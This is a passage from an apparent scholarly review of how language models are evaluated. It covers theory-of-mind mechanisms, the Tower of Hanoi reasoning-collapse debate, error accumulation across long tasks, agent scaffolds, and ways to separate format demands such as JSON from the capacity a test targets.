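Bloom and German used the photograph task to ask whether children's failures were specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used it to ask the same about a model's successes. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. An attention head collects information from earlier in the text, which the model uses to predict the next token. The researchers wanted to know which of the 1,920 heads affect the answer when a belief is out of date.

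Here are two stories about a food truck, simplified from theirs. In story A, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and Alice doesn't see it move. In story B, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. The model should say in both cases that Alice would go to Elm Avenue to find the truck, but her belief is out of date only in story A.

The researchers run the model on story A and record what one head outputs just before the answer. They then run it on story B, replace the same head's output with the recorded one, and leave the other heads' outputs alone at that step. If the head passes on the answer "Elm Avenue", the swap should make no difference, since that is already the answer to B. If it signals that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should shift towards the truck's old location in story B, which is Juniper Lane. The effect of the swap is

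score = [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] after the swap − [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] before the swap

where L is the raw number, called a logit, from which the model calculates an answer's probability. A positive score means that the swap moved the model towards Juniper Lane.

The researchers repeated this for every head and averaged over many pairs of stories, which gave them a list of 1,920 scores. They made similar lists for two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows the truck. The other uses the programming language Python. When a program changes an item in the list a, b also changes if it was set with "b = a", but keeps its old contents if it was set with "b = a.copy()".

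Largely the same attention heads mattered in the belief, photograph and Python tasks. Their scores correlated .76 between beliefs and photographs, .90 between beliefs and Python, and .85 between photographs and Python. The most important heads for detecting an outdated belief were in layers 29 to 35, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. When the two stories differed both in their answers and in whether the belief was out of date, the sum of the scores from the two simpler comparisons correlated .98 with the result.

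Two tasks could use the same heads for different purposes, so the researchers also tested whether the signals were interchangeable. They calculated how the outputs of 22 heads differed between up-to-date and outdated photographs, then added that difference while the model answered questions about Alice. This shifted its answers by 23.2 logits relative to a random change of the same size. A signal calculated from belief stories shifted them by 20.9, and one from Python by 15.6. Transfer in other directions was weaker. For instance, the Python signal had only 23% of the photograph signal's effect on questions about photographs. The model seems to use a partly shared signal to indicate that a stored version of the world no longer matches the present.

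### Does a general mechanism count against theory of mind?

These results count against the false-belief test as a measure of a special capacity for understanding minds. A system that could only keep track of outdated records might pass, and its score wouldn't distinguish it from a system that also understood what people want, notice or intend. This is Bloom and German's second reason applied to a model that passes.

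Sahin and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against theory of mind itself. A belief can go out of date just as a photograph can, so a general way of handling outdated information may be a good way to reason about beliefs. Rejecting it because humans do it differently would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence of specialised machinery. The results can count against the model if theory of mind is defined as having such machinery, but not if it is defined as the ability to predict people from what they believe, because the model does this in the stories.

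The experiment also leaves out part of the process. The researchers swapped outputs at the last token before the answer, and the model may already have worked out by then whether Alice saw the truck move. That earlier step could use information specific to people and what they see. Steele and colleagues found that models do use such information. When they changed which of two painters a character could see, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about the character's belief in 99% of cases.

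Sahin and colleagues similarly caution that failing to find a belief-specific mechanism doesn't show that none exists, and that their results do not establish "whether the models also perform mentalizing", meaning reasoning about mental states. They tested only two models, and their stories used only three templates and simple false beliefs, so the models may also have relied on the stories' regular structure.

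### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model that understands what Sally believes should be able to use that knowledge. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested this on SimpleToM, a benchmark with separate questions about what a character knows or believes and what the character will do. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two options for each question would have given about 50%, so the model was systematically predicting the wrong behaviour.

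Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%. So the model had failed partly because it didn't use information it could already report. The rest of the failure is harder to explain, because predicting behaviour also takes ordinary knowledge of how people act. But the behaviour question can't be dismissed as an extra demand, since the standard Sally-Anne test also asks what Sally will do.

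A model can identify people's beliefs correctly and still plan poorly with them. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models stories in which five people had different information about one another's calendars. The models had to state each person's beliefs and, separately, schedule five meetings in the way that would look best to one of them. In matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 got all the beliefs right but produced an optimal schedule only 67.9% of the time. When given the correct beliefs, it still succeeded only about 80% of the time, so much of the difficulty was in the scheduling. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, however, got 97% of the beliefs and all the schedules right.

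The same study included household tasks in which agents cooperate to move objects. Given the right beliefs, Qwen3.5-4B always correctly predicted where a person would go to fetch an object, but it completed only 8 of 40 full tasks. Claude completed 95% of the tasks without being given the beliefs, although it answered only 71% of the separate belief questions correctly. A model can complete a task without getting every belief right, so success is also imperfect evidence of theory of mind.

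Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual test by asking models to create beliefs. For example, a model could give someone a false belief about where an object is by letting them see it in one room, sending them away and then moving it to another. When the goal was a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about a matching story. GPT-5 succeeded on roughly 80% of tasks and showed no clear difference between acting and answering. People succeeded less often than GPT-5, but their success rate varied less across settings than any model's.

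## What demands do long reasoning and agent tasks add?

A model can answer the question about Sally with one word, but scheduling five meetings takes a long series of correct steps. Long tasks add demands because the model has to keep track of where it is in the task, stay within an output limit and complete hundreds of steps without a mistake. In 2025, researchers argued publicly about whether such demands explained a striking failure.

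### The collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

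Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, matching models without long reasoning did about as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but past a certain size both kinds scored almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure they also used fewer tokens to reason, though they mostly had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to reason, and that there may be a fundamental barrier to it.

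*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, presented the result as strong evidence against current models but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### Was the answer too long to write?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects, among other things, that some solutions were too long for the models to output. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 disks take 32,767. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes roughly 10,000 tokens for 10 disks and 328,000 for 15. The longer list is about five times the 64,000-token limit, so a model could not have written it out, however well it reasoned.

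The eight-disk solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens, so length can't explain the failures there. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the token limit and suggests that they chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In the current version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues have dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also report where the first error occurred, which was typically around move 40 with eight disks and within roughly the first 100 moves with ten. Early stopping may explain some failures, but it's a poor explanation for these, because a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, not one with an illegal move near the start.

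The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, so the models had received a score of zero for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues now use at most five pairs. They reply that performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings.

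Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt required the smallest number of moves, while the scoring program accepted any valid solution. Finding the minimum can be far harder than finding a valid solution, so a model that followed the prompt may have put effort into work that earned no credit.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen tested the Tower of Hanoi differently, by asking models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens each, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely.

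This shows that the models could produce a correct general method for a puzzle size at which they could not list the moves, but they may have recalled the method rather than worked it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that the solution is probably in the models' training data. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and is testing whether the student understands.

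If the test is meant to measure understanding of the puzzle, asking for a list of moves adds what Messick calls irrelevant difficulty, while asking for a program adds irrelevant easiness if the model can recite it. A fairer test would ask for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle.

### What the follow-ups found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model no longer had to write a very long answer, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models that had to write the whole solution never ran out of their 30,000 tokens, so the token limit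 was not the main reason they failed.

In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes 197 crossings but hardly any search, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back until everyone is over. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the puzzle requires.

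The output limit thus explains the impossible cases but not the failures on moderately sized towers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute those failures to the complexity of the puzzle itself. Occasional slips could also cause them, because the model must still get all 255 moves right even when it is asked for only a few at a time.

### A small error rate over many steps

The calculation that Schaeffer and colleagues used for the tokens of an answer also applies to the steps of a long task. If each of n steps is right with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. As before, this assumes that errors are independent. It also assumes that p stays the same and that the model never corrects a mistake. The table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

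| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 99% | Success if p = 99.9% | Success if p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

A model that gets single moves right 99% of the time would seem competent with five disks and almost incapable with eight. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the longest task that a model completes half the time, which is about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That gives 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can make the feasible task ten times longer.

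The formula also matters for interpreting a sudden collapse in accuracy. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions, then fell sharply, often by more than 50%. The researchers had proposed in advance that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, whereas reliance on rough patterns would produce an abrupt drop. But on the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a system that follows the right algorithm with a constant 0.1% error rate per move would fall from 77% accuracy at eight disks to 2% at twelve. An abrupt drop is therefore not enough to distinguish algorithmic reasoning from reliance on rough patterns.

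### Supplying the plan

Researchers can separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out) by giving the model the plan. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. So their difficulty was probably not in finding the method.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, such as 12 for "apple" and −5 for "chair". At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. When the models had to answer without writing out their working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

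Errors also became more frequent as the task went on, contrary to the assumption behind pⁿ. To find out why, the researchers varied how many wrong answers appeared in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, probably because training to predict text teaches a model to continue in the same manner, mistakes included. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

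Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one response. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number a model could do while still being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, went back to the Tower of Hanoi with an explicit rule for which disk to move. They numbered the disks in a random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and asked for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. The formula pⁿ fitted their data poorly, so they proposed that small inaccuracies in how the model attends to earlier text add up until they cross a threshold. If there are two main directions in which the model can go wrong, their formula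 becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

where r reflects how noisy the model is. With r = 0.00002, accuracy is 99% at 100 moves, 71% at 200 and 27% at 400. Constant independent errors that gave the same result at 100 moves would still leave it at 97% after 400. The new formula fitted most of the eight tasks they tried, though it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked there too once the prompt forced the model to use one particular method. A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, but it does show that a collapse can come from accumulated noise.

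Both sides find that models make mistakes while carrying out a method they already have. Sinha and colleagues think it is wrong to call this a failure of reasoning, while Shojaee and colleagues regard following logical steps as part of reasoning. Utsho and colleagues go further and define reasoning as producing a series of valid steps that reaches the goal, so every execution error counts as a reasoning failure. For someone who wants to know whether a model understands a puzzle, reliable execution over 1,000 moves is an auxiliary demand.

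### When the same step fails every time

If slips were rare and independent, researchers could correct them by dividing the task into small steps and taking votes on each one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Each model call handled a single move, several calls voted on each move, and the software discarded suspicious replies. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

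In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show why this worked for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and asked for one move at a time. Its error rate was at most 8% on any step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few.

Voting makes the second problem worse. Taking the majority of three independent replies reduces an 8% chance of the same error to 2%, but raises a 60% chance to 65%. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never finished the puzzle one move at a time, and voting raised its success rate to only 16%. When the software also had the model work out several moves ahead at the disputed steps, the rate rose to 56%.

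The difficult steps varied between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. With the same help, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour 80% of the time. Those puzzles take 323 moves, whereas the 2025 models' accuracy had collapsed at around 24 moves. GPT-5.2 had both the strategy and the extra software, so the comparison doesn't measure the models alone.

### Required formats

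The list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case of a required output format. Milder requirements, such as replying in JSON, are common. Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that strict formats lowered models' scores on reasoning tasks, although they often helped with classification. In one case, they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower because it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before writing any reasoning.

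The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, disputed the general conclusion. It reran the tasks with more closely matched prompts for the two formats, and structured output did slightly better than free text. The company has a business interest in that result, but its objection is reasonable because a comparison of formats should not also change how well the prompt explains the task.

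A format can even help with long calculations. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit was labelled with its place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt.

Failures to follow a format are easier to deal with. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, and Sinha and colleagues checked that formatting errors weren't the main cause of failure in their running-total task. Newer models still need such checks, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers in Sieker and Zarrieß's deduction task. More lenient scoring can't correct for a format that makes a model answer before it reasons, because that format changes the task.

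### The model and everything around it

An agent is a model that acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. Its score depends on the model, each part of the scaffold, the time and token limits, and the computers it runs on. To find out what one of these contributes, researchers have to change it and keep the rest fixed.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) compares how OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 perform with and without a tool for running code, on problems from the same pool. Each problem has a hidden formula made up of many terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, cancels out the effect of the known terms, and identifies the next one. A random guess would be right once in 220 tries.

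| Known terms | Sol 5.6 without tool | Sol 5.6 with tool | Opus 4.8 without tool | Opus 4.8 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Even these 2026 models failed almost completely on the longer problems without the tool. Koplow and colleagues used two smaller Qwen models to test whether the tool helped only by prompting the model to think in terms of a program. After a model solved a problem, they left the working program in view, switched off code execution and gave the model the next problem. Accuracy was no better than guessing, so the benefit came from running the code.

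The test set-up can also change the scores. The larger Qwen model often needed to run code only once, while the smaller one needed several attempts, so a limit of one run would have made the difference between them look bigger. Four of Sol's 50 requests at 255 terms failed because the server was overloaded. Its score is 96% without those requests and 88% if they count as wrong answers.

Scaffolds can matter as much as tools. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared carrying out a model's plan in a general loop that alternates between reasoning and acting with carrying it out in software designed for the type of plan the model had chosen. The specialized software raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real software. Because the effect varies so much,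 adding a fixed number of points to an agent's score can't correct for its scaffold.

More elaborate scaffolds aren't always better. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, the pair began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule. Scaffolds also differ in token use. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes an experiment in which agents that planned everything first and revised only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action, but used a half to a third of the tokens. A tight token limit could therefore make the agents that reasoned before every action look less capable. Millière and Rathkopf count such limits on computation as auxiliary factors.

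### Valid tasks and valid outcomes

Zhu and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), distinguish two requirements for testing agents. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capacity. Outcome validity means the scoring records a success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

The impossible River Crossing puzzles lacked task validity, because even an agent with perfect reasoning would have failed them. The simulator that checked the moves was still correct, since nobody had crossed safely. A task also lacks validity if an agent can pass it without the ability being tested, for example by finding the answer in a file that the benchmark's makers left on the computer.

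Outcome validity is harder to achieve for agents than for multiple-choice questions, because a program often has to judge the state of a whole computer or database. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, counted empty replies as successes on some tasks that had no permissible solution, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. They also criticised SWE-bench Verified for running too few tests on agents' repairs, which lets faulty ones pass. The rise from 36% to 44% with a better scaffold therefore shows only that more repairs passed the tests, and some of those repairs may not work.

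## How can a researcher tell whether a demand drives the score?

The more requirements a test has, the harder it is to tell from the score why a model failed. A researcher can learn more by checking the requirements one at a time. This section uses an invented example throughout, but published studies support each part of the procedure.

Suppose a researcher writes 200 short stories to test causal reasoning. In one, a man forgets to water his fern, and it dies after a hard frost that night. According to the story, such ferns can go a week without water but cannot survive frost. The question is whether the fern would have lived if the man had watered it, and the correct answer is "no", as it is for half the stories. The model must reply in JSON, for instance `{"cause": "frost", "answer": "no"}`. A program marks the "answer" field and counts any reply it can't read as wrong. A small model scores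 36% and a large one 88%. Random guessing would average 50% if every reply were readable, so the researcher needs to explain why the small model scored lower than that.

### List what success requires

The researcher defines causal reasoning as the ability to work out how changing one event would have changed the outcome. They then list everything a model must do to get a mark.

| Requirement | Part of the target capacity? | How to test it alone |
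|---|---|---|
| Follow the story | No | Ask what happened, and in what order |
| Understand the question | Disputed | Ask which of two paraphrases means the same |
| Work out what would have happened without the event | Yes | This is what the test is for |
| Reply in valid JSON | No | Supply the answer and ask for it in JSON |
| Give an answer the program can find | No | Have people mark a sample of replies, and compare |

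A question with "would have" and "if" is about causes, so understanding it could count as causal reasoning. The researcher has to decide whether it does before seeing any results, as with counting letters in the analogy puzzles.

The list may also show that the test doesn't need one of its requirements. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, requires arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 − 5, which the scoring program then calculates. GSM8K's makers also say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires, so that users can see which skill is associated with failure.

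### Measure each demand alone

For the demands that remain, Bean and colleagues recommend baselines, which are separate tests of the skills that a benchmark requires but doesn't aim to measure. If a test depends on world knowledge, for example, researchers should check whether the model has that knowledge, then adjust the score so that missing knowledge doesn't lower it.

In the example, the small model answers 97% of the questions about what happened in the stories and picks the right paraphrase 95% of the time. But when the researcher supplies the answer and asks the model only to format it as JSON, the output is valid 80% of the time. The large model scores at least 99% on all three tests. These results suggest that the JSON requirement is the most likely cause of the small model's lower score.

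The small model's 20-point loss on JSON alone understates how much JSON lowers its score on the real test. The model scores 36% in JSON and 70% when the researcher later lets it answer in plain text. Adding back the 20 points gives 56%, which would be right if the losses added up. Dividing 36% by 0.8 gives 45%, which would be right if JSON spoiled answers at random, whatever the story. Both corrections are too small because the demands interact. Writing JSON is harder for this model when it also has to think about the fern, and on the real test only 60% of its replies are valid.

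A model that does well on a baseline testing one demand alone may still lose points to that demand on the full test. For example, it may be able to follow a story when that is its only task, but lose track of it while working out an answer. Baselines can suggest which demands to investigate, but the researcher still has to change the test itself to see whether they affect the score.

### Change one demand and keep the content

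The researcher tests four models on the same 200 stories under three conditions. In the first, the model answers "yes" or "no" in plain text. In the second, it has one try at answering in JSON. In the third, it answers in JSON and the software repeats the request whenever it can't parse the reply, without revealing whether the answer was right. Bean and colleagues recommend such retries to separate trouble with a format from trouble with the task.

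| Model | Plain answer | JSON, one try | JSON, retries until readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 51% | 25% | 51% |
| Small | 70% | 36% | 60% |
| Medium | 80% | 68% | 78% |
| Large | 90% | 88% | 90% |

The small model loses 34 points when it has to use JSON. Retries recover 24 of them, which were lost because the program couldn't read the replies. The other 10 are harder to explain, because the model's answers are worse even when its JSON is valid. Perhaps the long instruction about JSON distracts it from the question. To test this, the researcher can keep that instruction in the prompt but tell the model at the end to answer in plain text. A score near 60% would suggest that the instruction causes the loss, and a score near 70% would suggest that writing JSON does. With only 200 stories, though, a 10-point difference is about twice its standard error (if we treat the two runs as independent),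 so it would be wise to write more stories before trying to explain it.

The tiny model loses 26 points, but its plain score is no better than chance. A demand gap shows that the demand lowers the score, but not that the model has the capacity being tested. The small model's plain score of 70% is better evidence of that capacity because it is more than five standard errors above chance. The gap shrinks from 34 points in the small model to 2 in the large one (1.4 to 0.2 in log odds), as Hu and Frank would predict if a demand were masking the capacity in weaker models.

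If allowing plain answers had not raised the score, the JSON requirement could still have been an obstacle. A model that misreads the question fails with or without JSON, so the researcher might have to remove both obstacles to see the effect of either.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which test school-level knowledge and common sense. Researchers usually score these benchmarks by checking which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt also presented the same questions as multiple choice, listing the four answers and having the model pick a letter. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, controlling for the amount of computation used to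 train each one.

In the usual format, the newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was statistically significant. In multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching the knowledge test MMLU out of multiple choice cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more.

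### Give every model the same practice

A researcher who can't remove a demand can sometimes make every model equally used to it. Developers may use what they know about a test to shape a model's training, for instance by adding question-and-answer material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It isn't cheating, because the test items stay out of the training data, but it gives some models much more practice than others.

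To measure the advantage, they tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point on the log scale at which models start to beat chance. α is the rate at which accuracy rises past that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

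The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this training, so the newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. As a check, the researchers gave the training only to copies of the older models. The copies then led the untrained originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and these leads disappeared after both groups received further training.

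Practice also lowered the amount of training computation at which models seemed to acquire an ability. Without practice, models needed about as much as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to beat chance on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, the amount used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia was enough.

The newer models had a head start, so giving every model the same extra training makes the groups equally prepared only if practice eventually stops helping. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that it does. The practice must also resemble the test. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, perhaps because most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

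A claim about what the models could do before practice requires the stronger assumption that practice taught them the format and not the capacity. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions on other material, but much less so for GSM8K, because 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model some maths. In the fern example, the researcher should have the models practise JSON on a subject without causes, such as the capitals of countries. If the small model then scored close to 70% in JSON, nobody could object that it had learned causal reasoning from the practice.

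Even the choice of practice material can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the source. They propose training on the test questions instead, without the answers. The model first trains on a single question with its answer, to learn the format. It then answers each test question many times, and training rewards the most common answer.

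This method made results from different tests more consistent. On two maths benchmarks, one multiple-choice and one not, the correlation between models' rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, the small model Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9% to 42.3%. Without the single answered question, another small model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies, because the method rewards the most common answer whether or not it is correct.

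Wang and Heckel attribute the gains to familiarity with the task, but rewarding a model's most common answer also trains it to give that answer more often. A model that gets a problem right in four tries out of ten, with its wrong answers scattered, could learn to get it right almost every time. Whether it could already solve the problem before training depends on how reliably a model must succeed to count as having the capacity.

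### Compare the score with other measures

Correlations need many models, so the researcher now tests 40. The researcher gives each one both versions of the causal test, the JSON baseline, and a different test of causal reasoning, in which people grade the model's written explanations of accidents. The correlations below are invented.

| | Explanations of accidents | JSON baseline |
|---|---|---|
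| Causal test, JSON answers | .50 | .80 |
| Causal test, plain answers | .75 | .35 |

Scores on the JSON version agree more with scores on a test of JSON than with scores on another test of causal reasoning, so differences between models' scores mostly reflect how well they handle the format. The plain version shows the opposite pattern, as a measure of causal reasoning should. The accident test doesn't use JSON, so a shared format can't explain the agreement.

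The .75 could still come largely from model size, because larger models tend to do better at everything. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of the same size:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²) × (1 − r₂ₛ²)]

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with the logarithm of size. If both of those are .80, the result is (.75 − .64) / .36, or about .31. Much of the agreement has gone. But if larger models really are better at causal reasoning, holding size constant also removes some of what the researcher wants to measure. The .31 is probably too harsh and the .75 too generous.

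With enough tests, a researcher can try to estimate several capacities at once. The basic latent factor model is

x = Lf + e

In the factor model x = Lf + e, x is the list of one model's scores on all the tests, and f is a shorter list of its levels on the unobserved underlying factors. L is a table of loadings, the weights of each factor in each test, and e is the part of each score specific to that test, including error. Suppose a model is one unit above average in causal reasoning and one unit below average in handling formats. If the JSON test has loadings of 0.4 and 0.7 on these factors, the model's expected score is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, which is below average. If the plain test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.1, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is above average. Convergent validity requires tests of the same capacity to load on the same factor, and discriminant validity requires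 tests of other capacities to load on it less.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was .64. It fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

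The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Kearns thinks this factor represents model size. The fitting procedure isn't given model sizes, but it tends to produce factors that explain why scores rise and fall together, and larger models do better on most tasks. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in other benchmark scores and named it "Artificial General Ability".

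Kearns therefore combined the factor model with scaling laws, equations that predict performance from a language model's size or training. In the combined model, each factor depends partly on the logarithm of the language model's size, and scores follow an S-shaped curve because accuracy levels off near chance at the bottom and near 100% at the top. Three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

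The size term may not explain this result. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also accounted for less than half (47%) of the variation in the original dominant factor. These findings are compatible with a general ability that grows with size, so Kearns goes further than the evidence in calling the factor illusory.

The fit statistics are mixed. With the curve in both versions, adding size slightly worsened the comparative fit index, from .984 to .978 (1 is perfect), but improved the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, from 222,703 to 219,439 (lower is better).

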